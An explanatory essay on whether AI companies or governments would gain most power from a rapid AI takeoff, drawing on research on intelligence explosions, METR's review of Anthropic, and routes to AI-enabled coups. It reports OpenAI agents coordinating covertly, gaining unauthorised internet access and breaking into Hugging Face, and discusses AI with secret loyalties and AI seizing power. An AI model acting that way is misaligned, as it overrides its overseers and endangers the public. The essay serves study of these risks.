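# Whether companies or governments would gain most from an AI takeoff

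## The question and the terms

A handful of private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable artificial intelligence. If progress in AI becomes very fast, whoever controls the leading systems at the time could gain enormous wealth or unchecked power over other people. That could be a company and its chief executive, since companies have the technology, or a government and its head, since governments have armies, courts and the legal means to take a company's property. People who study AI governance disagree about which is more likely, and about whether rule by an unaccountable company would be as bad as rule by a dictator.

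Public debate about AI and tyranny is mostly about authoritarian states, especially China. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a 19,000-word essay on the dangers of powerful AI. He argued, in Semafor's summary, that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he also called companies "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, and admitted that this was awkward for someone in his job to write. A month later, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reported his unease at how much power had collected in the AI industry, almost overnight and by accident.

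Sorting rulers into democrats and autocrats leaves out a lot. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay critical of Amodei's position, objects that "authoritarian" describes how a state treats its own people, not whether it threatens people elsewhere. The label also doesn't obviously apply to a company, which has no citizens and holds no public elections.

### Takeoff and intelligence explosion

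An AI takeoff is a period in which AI capabilities rise from roughly human level to far beyond it, over months or a few years. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff driven by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues, some of them staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, describes it as years of advances squeezed into months or less. As AI systems take on more of the research, they effectively enlarge the research workforce. That workforce produces better AI systems, which make the workforce larger and faster again. Some of this is already happening. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

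Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues express this as *r*, the returns to research effort. If AI does all the research, progress fades when *r* is below 1, continues at a steady rate when *r* is exactly 1, and accelerates when *r* is above 1, because growth in research labour then outruns the diminishing returns. They cite central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, progress would reach ten times today's rate in about a year and a half.

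Other obstacles may well prevent an intelligence explosion. The estimates rest on limited data, and it is unclear whether useful experiments need more computing power as models grow. If they need proportionally more, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone cannot produce an explosion.

The speed of a takeoff matters because it affects whether rivals can keep one another in check. Courts, legislatures, company boards, competitors and foreign armies restrain one another today partly because none of them is vastly more capable than the rest. Chan and colleagues argue that these checks stop working once one actor can think and execute far better than the others. If capability rose slowly, rivals would have time to catch up and legislators would have time to pass laws, so the question of who gains would look much more like ordinary competition policy.

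### Wealth and control

"Beneficiary" here means whoever gains the most wealth from a takeoff (the economic sense) or the most control over others (the political sense). Someone could gain one without the other. Shareholders could make fortunes without being able to give anyone an order, and an autocrat could make his position unassailable while his country fell behind.

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt a definition from the sociologist Max Weber. Power is an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Money alone often fails that test, because a government can tax it, regulate it or confiscate it. Companies are also still small next to countries. By the reckoning of 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a research profile from a careers-advice organisation, no company earns as much as 1% of the world's output,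 while the largest national share is just under a quarter. (The comparison flatters governments somewhat, since no government has its whole country's output to spend.)

Money can lead to control, though, and 80,000 Hours describes one way this might happen. Governments now have a selfish reason to look after their people, because healthy, educated workers pay more tax. If AI did most of the work and a few AI companies supplied most of the tax revenue, that reason would disappear. Elections might continue as before while officials paid more attention to the companies than to voters.

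Extreme power concentration lies at the far end, where a handful of people decide the future and nobody can check them. Stead and Hobbs set three conditions for it: AI enables the actor to acquire the power, the actor uses it to disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. The last condition is usually called lock-in. A company that grew immensely rich while courts and voters could still control it would not qualify, and neither would a coup that collapsed after a month. A power grab is an attempt by a person or small group to gain control that existing law and institutions would deny them, and even a successful one need not lead to extreme power concentration. 80,000 Hours observes that no single institution, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions today.

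### Who the candidates are

Forethought's research report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize a state. It names the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to try. They could rely on AI workforces openly loyal to them, AI systems with hidden loyalties, or exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. Other actors could also gain the most from a takeoff, since doing so does not require a coup.

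- The chief executive of a frontier AI company, meaning a company that trains the most capable models of its time. The gain is personal, and may come at the expense of the company's own board, staff and shareholders.
- A company as an institution. Nobody inside it need want to rule. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, includes the example of people who hand more and more decisions to AI tools from the top two companies, so that the owners' influence grows without anyone seizing anything.
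- A group of platforms. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) adds data, software and distribution to the list of things a few companies hold, and argues that together these let them shape the conditions in which everyone else uses AI.
- An elected head of government, who could use AI to escape the limits of the office. A seizure of unchecked power by a head of government who already holds office is an executive coup.
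- An autocrat. Autocrats have fewer legal limits to escape, but as Forethought points out, even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers. AI could end that dependence.
- A military command, which might control autonomous weapons and turn them on the civilian leaders it is supposed to obey.
- An alliance of company and government. 80,000 Hours imagines a council of officials and laboratory executives in which one company holds only three of nine seats, but also supplies the AI systems that advise the council.

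*AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) argues that AI companies already make the kinds of geopolitical decisions once left to states, and that states have a reason to remove obstacles for them because these companies add to national power. On this view, a government and its leading AI company may spend more time helping each other than fighting, and outsiders could find it hard to tell which is in charge.

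A lead can also pass between companies and governments. Nationalisation, in which a government takes ownership or effective control of a private company, would transfer the company's lead to the state. The lead would pass from the state to a company if an executive gained a hold over the officials meant to supervise him.

### Four questions

"Who gains most?" is too large a question to answer in one go. It breaks into four, and the evidence for each is different.

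Companies are now ahead of governments in developing the strongest AI, and getting there first may matter a lot. According to ABC News, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told a federal court in 2026 that the first company to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that surpasses people at many tasks) would have a very big advantage and a growing lead over everyone else.

Whoever builds a technology first may not keep control of it. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a fictional scenario with commentary, cites J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. He lost his security clearance once the government no longer needed him and he had begun to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons.

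*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* argues that concentrated power does the most harm where the people affected cannot understand a decision, negotiate its terms, switch to another provider or get anyone to review it. The paper applies this test of accountability to companies, but it works for governments too. Someone living under an autocracy may be unable to do any of these things, and leaving a country is much harder than cancelling a subscription.

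How bad each ruler would be depends on what the ruler wants, what restrains the ruler, and what sort of person gets to the top of a company or a state. People who argue about this last point often bring up psychopathy, a personality pattern of low empathy and remorse, shallow emotion, manipulation and boldness. Researchers measure it by degree, so a person can score high on some of these traits without having a disorder.

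The four answers can differ. A company could develop the strongest AI first and lose it to a government within weeks. That government could be easier to hold to account than the company but still do more damage if its leaders escaped control.

### The assumption that AI obeys

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Most writing about who would gain from a takeoff assumes that alignment works well enough for the AI to do what its controllers want. AI Futures Project is unusually open about this assumption. Its scenario assumes that developers succeed in giving AI systems the intended goals, and also that nobody can confidently check what those goals are, since otherwise somebody would discover the plot. In the commentary, AI Futures Project acknowledges that these assumptions are in tension, because it is hard to see how developers could be sure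 they had instilled the right goals if no one can tell what an AI system's goals are. It adds that the first assumption "might very well be false".

There is some reason to take that seriously. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

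Forethought warns that if the assumption fails, a person who seizes power with AI may hold it only until the AI systems take it for themselves. In that case, neither a company nor a government would benefit. AI Futures Project adds that a loyal AI system and one merely exploiting its master would look much the same from outside, so the would-be ruler could not be sure which he had.

### The founders' emails about an "AGI dictatorship"

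People in the AI industry, including OpenAI's founders, have feared for a decade that one person might rule through AI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* transcribes messages made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and OpenAI's own posts. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Musk that if humanity was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In 2016 Musk complained of a "one mind to rule the world philosophy" at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. A few weeks later he wrote that OpenAI existed to keep AI's power out of the hands of any one company or person.

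Their first remedy also relied on a very small group. In June 2015, Altman suggested that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it wasn't obvious what that meant, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and Altman would decide. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

By 2017 the founders had concluded that AGI would cost billions of dollars and that they needed a company that could take investment. In July Greg Brockman, a co-founder, sketched the path as a non-profit, then a for-profit from 2018, then a "government project", with two question marks for the date. The founders then fell out over control. In August Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and the others, told Musk that Brockman and the scientist Ilya Sutskever insisted on an ironclad agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. On 13 September Musk proposed that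 he have "initial control" of the new company. He said this would change quickly, and that he expected to end up with about a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen.

A week later Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email that he and Brockman had both signed. OpenAI (2024) published it in full, and OpenAI (2025) quotes from it in its counterclaims against Musk. The two wrote that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to absolute control, whatever he intended now, and that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They reminded him that he feared such a dictatorship from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and said they shared the fear. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how AGI connected to his political goals. They blamed themselves too, for letting the prospect of financial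 return keep them from pressing the issue of control.

Threatening to resign gives a company's staff some power over its leader only while the company needs them. Musk had told staff that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, arguing that the company would matter far more than any individual once it was really on track to AGI.

Musk answered nine minutes later that discussions were over, and he left the board the following February. OpenAI chose which messages to publish on its website while defending itself against him, so the selection is hardly neutral. The emails show that founders worried about a structure that would let one man become a dictator if he chose to, but not that he planned to. At the trial in spring 2026, ABC News reported, both camps said that no one person should control AGI, and each accused the other's leader of wanting that control. The court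 never settled that point. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge said she had been ready to dismiss the claims on the spot, Fortune (2026) reported.

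## How rapid AI progress could favour a company

Companies train the strongest models, so if AI speeds up AI research, this will probably happen inside a company first. In theory, that company could then pull ahead of its rivals, its chief executive could take personal control of the advantage, and outsiders could realise how large it is only when it is too late to do much about it. Any of these steps could fail, and turning the lead into control over a country is the hardest.

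### Small leads and large gaps

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) notes that the leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, and that ChatGPT and Claude are fairly interchangeable. During an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months would matter far more, because the leader would make much more progress in that time.

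A lead of a given length gives a larger advantage in capability when progress is faster. Suppose capability doubles at a steady pace and a rival follows the leader's path a fixed number of months behind. The ratio of the leader's capability to the rival's is then 2 raised to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, a three-month lead makes the leader 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, times as capable as the rival. If progress runs ten times faster, capability doubles roughly every eleven days, and the same lead makes the leader about 320 times as capable.

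| Pace of progress | Doubling time | What a three-month lead is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Starting pace | 3.6 months | 1.8 times |
| Twice as fast | 1.8 months | 3.2 times |
| Five times as fast | 0.72 months | 18 times |
| Ten times as fast | 0.36 months | 320 times |

A tenfold speed-up raises the advantage to its tenth power, which is why the last row looks so extreme.

The measure is only illustrative. Capability has no natural unit, and a model that scores 320 times higher on some scale might do 320 times as much useful work or the same work slightly more reliably. The calculation also keeps the rival exactly three months behind, but a real rival would fall further back if it couldn't automate its own research and would catch up if it copied the leader's methods. The tenfold pace matches Chan and colleagues' conditional projection, but nobody has observed it.

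Cotra describes two ways a company could use a lead of this size. It could sell its AI to everyone, including the police and the armed forces, who would need it because nothing else could defend them against AI that strong. In her words, we would then have to rely "entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude". Or the company could keep its best systems to itself and have them design weapons.

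### What METR found at Anthropic

The best public evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

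The published part of the case relies heavily on one index, Anthropic's in-house version of a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, that index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because the earlier scores for Anthropic's models were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. An acceleration of 1.1 would matter little, so the case depends heavily on the evidence behind METR's preference for 2.

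METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. If the information could do that, part of Anthropic's lead is knowledge that rivals lack and could use, as the lead-time argument requires.

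METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) does not explain it. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though some researchers told METR they see "signs of life".

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of the overall pace of AI progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. (She is employed at METR, but did not work on the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version.) Better models come partly from better algorithms and partly from more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply the whole acceleration, so algorithmic progress must run about two to three times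 as fast. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from experiments, which also need compute. If both matter equally and only the researchers speed up, their speed-up has to be the square of the algorithmic gain, or between four and nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, which raises her rough guess to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

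She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. If so, people inside the company already have something that people outside lack. But a doubled pace is far less than a tenfold one, and on the illustrative numbers above, it makes a three-month lead worth a factor of 3.2 instead of 1.8.

The case for a decisive lead therefore depends on the acceleration continuing. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. Unfortunately Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, complains, so outsiders must take this part on trust. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, another name for AI improving AI.)

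### How a lead becomes one person's power

Even a company with a large technical lead employs thousands of people, many of whom would refuse to help their boss take over a country. Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove this protection if the systems were made loyal to a single leader, had secret loyalties, or were available only to a few people.

An AI workforce has singular loyalty if it is openly built to obey one leader or a small group. This could arise in a company without anyone plotting it, since employers already expect employees to follow instructions. Forethought imagines a company that builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to carry out any legal instruction. Some of the engineers want ethical limits too, but management overrules them, arguing that limits would hurt productivity. Once the system is in place, the executive no longer needs the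 engineers who objected.

An executive already controls his company in most respects, but soldiers and civil servants do not answer to him. He could gain power over them through AI systems with secret loyalties, meaning a hidden disposition to serve someone other than their apparent master. If a government or an army came to depend on AI systems secretly loyal to him, he could direct it without holding office there. Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the most likely source of secret loyalties, ahead of government officials and foreign adversaries, because they have so much influence over how their companies build AI.

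Giving a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing would be very hard today. Researchers have trained models to deceive users, but Forethought describes the deception so far as basic and easy to discover. It expects secret loyalties to become easier to create as AI does more of the development work. Detection methods will improve too, but no one knows whether they will improve faster than the methods for creating secret loyalties.

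Exclusive access means that a few people can use the strongest AI capabilities while everyone else has weaker ones. An executive at an AI company has a head start over almost anyone in getting it. Forethought reported that, as of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. Rising costs could leave even fewer companies competing for the lead. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027.

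Access could also narrow within the leading company. A safety-minded company might sensibly stop most of its staff from using models that can design weapons or break into computer networks. The chief executive could demand an exemption, arguing that restrictions slow him down, and few employees could refuse him. Automating research would then remove the main reason to give anyone else access. Exclusive access would make the other two dangers worse, because auditors with weaker AI would struggle to check what stronger AI had built.

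### From industrial dominance to military force

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. Three of them, through a flawed chain of command, secret loyalties or hacking, work only if the armed forces have already handed weapons over to AI. In the fourth, which needs no such handover and suits a company best, an executive builds up an enormous civilian industry and converts it into military force.

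Nobody can currently build a private army in secret, because it takes many people a long time and somebody would talk or notice. Forethought argues that AI from a single project could eventually put more thought into military research in a few months than the rest of the world does in a decade. It calculates that by 2030 a company could plausibly run millions or billions of AI workers, if AI used computing power as efficiently as the human brain does. Robots would do the manual work. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot now costs about $18 an hour to run and might one day cost less than $1.

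In its illustrative story, a company's AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates. The company automates office work and then physical work, replaces all its own employees, and invents years' worth of technology in months. It uses trillions of dollars from customers and investors to pay for factories and general-purpose robots. Officials worry about monopoly and try to break the company up. In response, the chief executive has his robots build a large force of small drones, uses it against military and government leaders, and declares himself acting head of state.

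Until the last step, this executive may not have broken any law. He can hire, borrow and build in the open, which makes this scenario more believable than one about a secret army. The government would also have plenty of warning, because nobody could overlook a company with trillions of dollars and its own robot industry, and only the switch to weapons would have to be secret.

The company would not need to match a whole national army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. Soldiers who plan a coup usually have comrades elsewhere in the army who may decide to wait and see. A company using drones would have no such comrades, so the executive would need either to paralyse the armed forces or to have weapons so advanced that they could not respond.

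Selling its AI to everyone would move the company towards control without any fighting, and perhaps without threats. Cotra argues that a government whose police and military depended on a single supplier would have trouble resisting that supplier. She writes that if the AI obeyed the company or its chief executive ahead of the normal chain of command, it would be as though double agents ran the whole government.

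### Progress that outsiders cannot see

All of this is easier if nobody outside the company knows how strong its AI has become. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, examines internal deployment, which it defines as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it.

The public mostly learns what AI can do when companies release products, but an intelligence explosion could happen without a release, entirely on computers that a company already controls. Stix and colleagues argue that companies have a strong reason to use their best models internally. AI researchers are a company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a model that can do their job may be worth more inside the company than on the market. As competition intensified, companies might release less and less to avoid helping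 their competitors, and some models might only ever be used internally.

Stix and colleagues warn that an internal intelligence explosion could let a company accumulate economic and political power undetected and disrupt democratic institutions, either gradually or abruptly. Rules for internal deployment appeared to be absent when they wrote in April 2025. They examined more than twenty enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union and found that "deploy" could be read broadly enough in most of them to include internal use, though a court or regulator would still have to adopt that reading.

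Anthropic's conduct in 2026 gives some idea of how much outsiders miss when they see only public models. Mowshowitz observes that the public models alone can be explained as one big jump in an otherwise steady pace of progress. That explanation no longer fit once METR added Anthropic's unreleased models.

Anthropic also described its progress differently in public and in private. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic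 that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. METR also thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic invited METR's evaluators in and gave them the private version, which differed from the public one in how much confidence it expressed. A company hiding an intelligence explosion would presumably not have done this. Still, the public learned of the difference only because Anthropic allowed METR to look.

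Complete secrecy would be hard to fund. Chips and electricity are expensive, and a company that withheld all its best work would have to persuade investors to keep paying for something customers could not buy. In Forethought's own scenario, the company earns and raises trillions. Partial secrecy is more likely, with a company selling good models while using much better ones itself, and the public underestimating the difference.

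### Would competitors keep up?

The leading companies are close to one another, which is the most obvious reason to doubt that one of them could dominate the rest. METR studied one company, and if that company's rivals are accelerating just as much, nobody's lead in months has grown.

Equal acceleration doesn't keep capabilities equal. In the arithmetic above, the leader and its rival follow the same path at the same pace, yet the gap between them widens from 1.8 to 320. Competition does limit how long the leader has each level of capability to itself. The rival reaches that level three months later, though the leader may be far ahead by then. Three months might be long enough to find weaknesses in every important computer network, but it is a very short time to build an industrial empire. If progress slowed for any reason, the rival would close most of the gap.

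A leader would therefore want to lengthen the gap. Forethought mentions that the leader could buy up chips, lobby for restrictions on competitors or sabotage them. Rivals can shorten the gap by hiring the leader's staff or working out its methods, which Anthropic's redactions were presumably meant to prevent. Forethought thinks that the danger is much higher with a single leading project but remains serious with several, since an executive could misuse AI against the state even if another company had AI that was nearly as good. The claim about several projects is weaker, because companies with comparable AI could supply the government with defences, and each would have a strong interest in avoiding a competitor's dictatorship.

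### Chips, factories and slow experiments

Even brilliant AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where "compute" is the computing power available for research. Under this formula, ten times as much research labour yields only about 3.5 times the progress if compute stays the same, but ten times the progress if compute also grows tenfold. A company whose researchers suddenly become more productive therefore has a strong reason to buy them more computing power.

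Tadepalli argues that counting this extra compute lowers AI's own share of Anthropic's acceleration to less than half, compared with METR's guess of 80%. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, which is separate from this extra compute. The dispute matters here because a company can accelerate in secret much more easily through better software than through new data centres. Chips come from other companies, data centres sit in some country's territory, and both need electricity. Tadepalli concludes that his result supports regulations that restrict research compute.

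Outside software, progress would be slower still. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that AI able to replace human researchers could drive a century of technological progress in a decade. They expect mathematics, computer science and other fields that rely on reasoning or simulation to speed up most, while particle physics and drug development lag because their experiments are slow or expensive. Developing weapons and robots also requires building and testing physical prototypes.

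These limits would make it hard for a company to turn a three-month software lead into an army. But they are only partly reassuring, because governments also have slow processes. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that during the COVID-19 pandemic, the US drug regulator held a key meeting on a vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it had to give fifteen days' public notice of such meetings. At the illustrative tenfold pace, AI capability would double nearly three times in a month. Signing an emergency order probably takes less time than building a factory, but passing a contested law or resolving an antitrust case can easily take longer.

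### How hard it is to seize hard power

Jake Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, thinks people in AI safety greatly underestimate how hard it is to overpower a modern military. He once commanded a company in the US military and was responsible for about $400 million of helicopters, drones, vehicles and weapons. He writes that AI agents controlling the entire internet and power grid could have disabled virtually none of it.

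He is writing about rogue AI, meaning AI that acts against everyone's wishes, including its developer's. He considers three ways it might gain hard power: taking over existing weapons, building its own, or getting the armed forces to stand down. He grants that any single obstacle could be overcome, but argues that the whole sequence is improbable because so many unlikely things have to go right together.

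He describes obstacles to an AI taking over existing weapons, and a hostile company executive would face almost the same ones. The United States has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People operate most of the military's equipment, which is physically guarded and not connected to the internet. Even the drones that the military describes as AI-enabled mostly have human pilots, use narrow AI rather than general-purpose models, and need people to launch them.

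The military is also unlikely to replace all this quickly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command systems until 2019. Forethought expects armies to automate faster than that for fear of falling behind other countries, especially in a crisis. Steckler's examples give good reason to doubt this, at least for the next few years, and they make every route that depends on AI already running the armed forces less plausible.

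They do much less against a company that builds its own weapons. Slow adoption makes an army harder to hijack but easier to outclass, and Forethought's industrial route assumes no military AI at all. A company would face the same delays in factories and supply chains as a rogue AI, but it could deal with them legally, by signing contracts, buying land and hiring people who didn't know of any further purpose. A rogue AI would have to use theft or deception. Steckler also expects the world to become more alert to AI risks in the meantime, but people may well watch for rogue AI more closely than for danger from a profitable manufacturer that employs local people.

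An executive trying to persuade the armed forces not to fight can meet ministers, fund campaigns and offer a government things it needs, none of which an escaped AI system can easily do. But an executive also has a body and an address, so the police can arrest him.

Steckler's first requirement, that the AI must want to take over, does not apply to a coup by a company, because the person directing the AI would be the one who wants power. The company would instead need an AI that obeys, an executive willing to give the order, and colleagues who fail to stop him. Steckler's argument makes a sudden corporate coup look far-fetched while armies remain mostly human. It does not rule out a company gradually gaining wealth and influence, since that does not require defeating an army.

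### Safeguards aimed at companies

Cotra prefers two legal requirements. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants to buy it. They would also have to train their models to put obeying the law ahead of obeying the company, and have controls that stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training a model to do otherwise. She considers trying to keep several companies level with one another, but rejects this as the main answer because a tighter race leaves less time for safety work and nobody could arrange the result precisely.

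The rule on internal models directly addresses exclusive access and hidden progress. Its serious drawback is that some of those models might help buyers attack computer networks or develop weapons. Forethought would share general planning and intellectual abilities widely. Where that is too dangerous, it would give access to many people within the company, its auditors and oversight bodies, and both the executive and legislative branches of government. Selling a model would not make its customers equal to the company. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough figure that AI companies run their systems with 10,000 times more compute than the public does, so a customer with the same model would still be far behind.

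Obedience to the law would prevent the violent end of Forethought's story but might not prevent anything before it, because the executive builds his industrial base legally. Forethought points out that creating a secret loyalty might not be illegal either. It therefore wants companies' model specs, the documents that set out how their models should behave, to explicitly forbid this. Models should refuse to help anyone get around a company's security or create secret loyalties, and the company should log and review how its own people use AI. Several independent groups should test whether the models follow these rules.

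Two of its other recommendations aim more directly at the person in charge. Outside auditors would check models for hidden loyalties, with thorough access to their workings and training data. The company's internal security would have to be strong enough to stop its senior executives as well as thieves and spies. Forethought also wants companies to disclose what their models can do and how they use their computing power, and governments to have substantial oversight of weapons research once AI makes it powerful enough. It recommends that armies develop their systems with AI from several independent companies, so that no single supplier could control them all.

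Stix and colleagues would add rules on who inside a company may use which models, a dedicated board to supervise internal deployment, and reports to selected government agencies before a company starts using a powerful model internally.

A chief executive who can order these safeguards can often cancel them too. Forethought accepts this but thinks they would still help, because contracts and government oversight are harder for one person to abandon, and removing a well-established safeguard for no good reason would alarm colleagues. It also suspects that many people would seize power only if they had an easy chance, so removing that chance may be enough to stop them. That seems right about opportunists, but it may not stop someone more determined.

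Both of Cotra's proposals need a third party to check that companies comply, and METR's weeks at Anthropic are the closest thing to a trial. METR took no payment and could tell the public that Anthropic had withheld important evidence. But Anthropic decided what METR could publish. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check partway through, which would have covered how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. An inspector that needs a company's invitation can't do the job Cotra has in mind, so her proposals would require a law giving the inspector the right to enter companies and to report its findings to someone with the power to act.

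## What governments can do that companies cannot

Only a government can give an inspector the right to enter a company's building, because only a government can send the police if the company refuses. Governments have many powers like this that even the richest company lacks. A company that builds the strongest AI still operates on some country's land, subject to that country's laws and within reach of its army.

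### What each power does to a company

- Armed force settles the matter if nothing else does. A data centre is a huge building at a known address, and a few hundred soldiers could occupy it in an afternoon.
- Courts and police usually make soldiers unnecessary. A judge can freeze a company's accounts or forbid it to release a model, and an executive who ignores the order can go to prison.
- Intelligence services can find out what a company keeps from the public, by intercepting messages or recruiting employees, though democracies restrict spying on their own citizens.
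- Control of land and energy affects how fast a company can grow. A data centre needs a site, permits and a connection to the grid, and officials can delay any of them without even mentioning AI.
- Export controls limit where a company may sell its products, and can cut a foreign company off from the best chips.
- Secrecy law can stop a company from publishing or selling what it has invented. The US government can already order inventors to keep a patent application secret on national security grounds. Secrecy also shields the government itself, since voters can't object to a project they have never heard of.
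- Compulsory production powers let a government decide which customers a company serves first.

A government can use any of these powers without good AI of its own, at least until the company has weapons or has persuaded officials not to act.

### The Defense Production Act

Americans who discuss compulsory powers over AI usually mean the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains what the 1950 act now allows. Title I lets the president require businesses to accept and prioritize federal contracts. Title III lets him pay for new production through loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII provides for voluntary agreements with industry and a reserve of executives whom the government can call into service.

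Title I could give the Pentagon priority over other customers for an AI company's computing power, but the government could not use it to take over the company. The original Act included a power to requisition property, but that power lapsed in June 1953 (Nicastro, 2024). In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. A president who wanted the government to own a frontier AI company would probably need a new law or a willing seller.

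It is also unclear how much the Act could make a company change its product. The Institute for Law & AI points out in a commentary that Congress designed these powers for steel mills and tank factories, and that they are an awkward fit for a dispute about AI safety guardrails. Ordering a company to serve the Pentagon first is much like ordering a mill to roll steel for tanks, but making it retrain a model without safety restrictions is more like ordering it to design something new. This difference became a practical concern in February 2026, when the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*).

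Presidents have stretched the Act a long way, though. The Biden administration used it to make AI companies report their safety tests, according to Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have used an ever wider definition of national defence to subsidise industries they favour. A bill that a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026 would allow Title I orders only during a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency, but a president could meet the first condition by declaring a national emergency.

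President Trump says existing law already lets him deal with threats from AI. In *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, Phillips (2026) reports that experts warn nobody has tested these laws on frontier models. Congress also has to keep renewing the Defense Production Act, which Phillips expected to expire in December 2026. Taxpayers for Common Sense records two lapses, one in October and November 2025 and another of about ten months in 1990 and 1991, which is long enough that an entire takeoff could happen in that time.

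### A company must get past its own government

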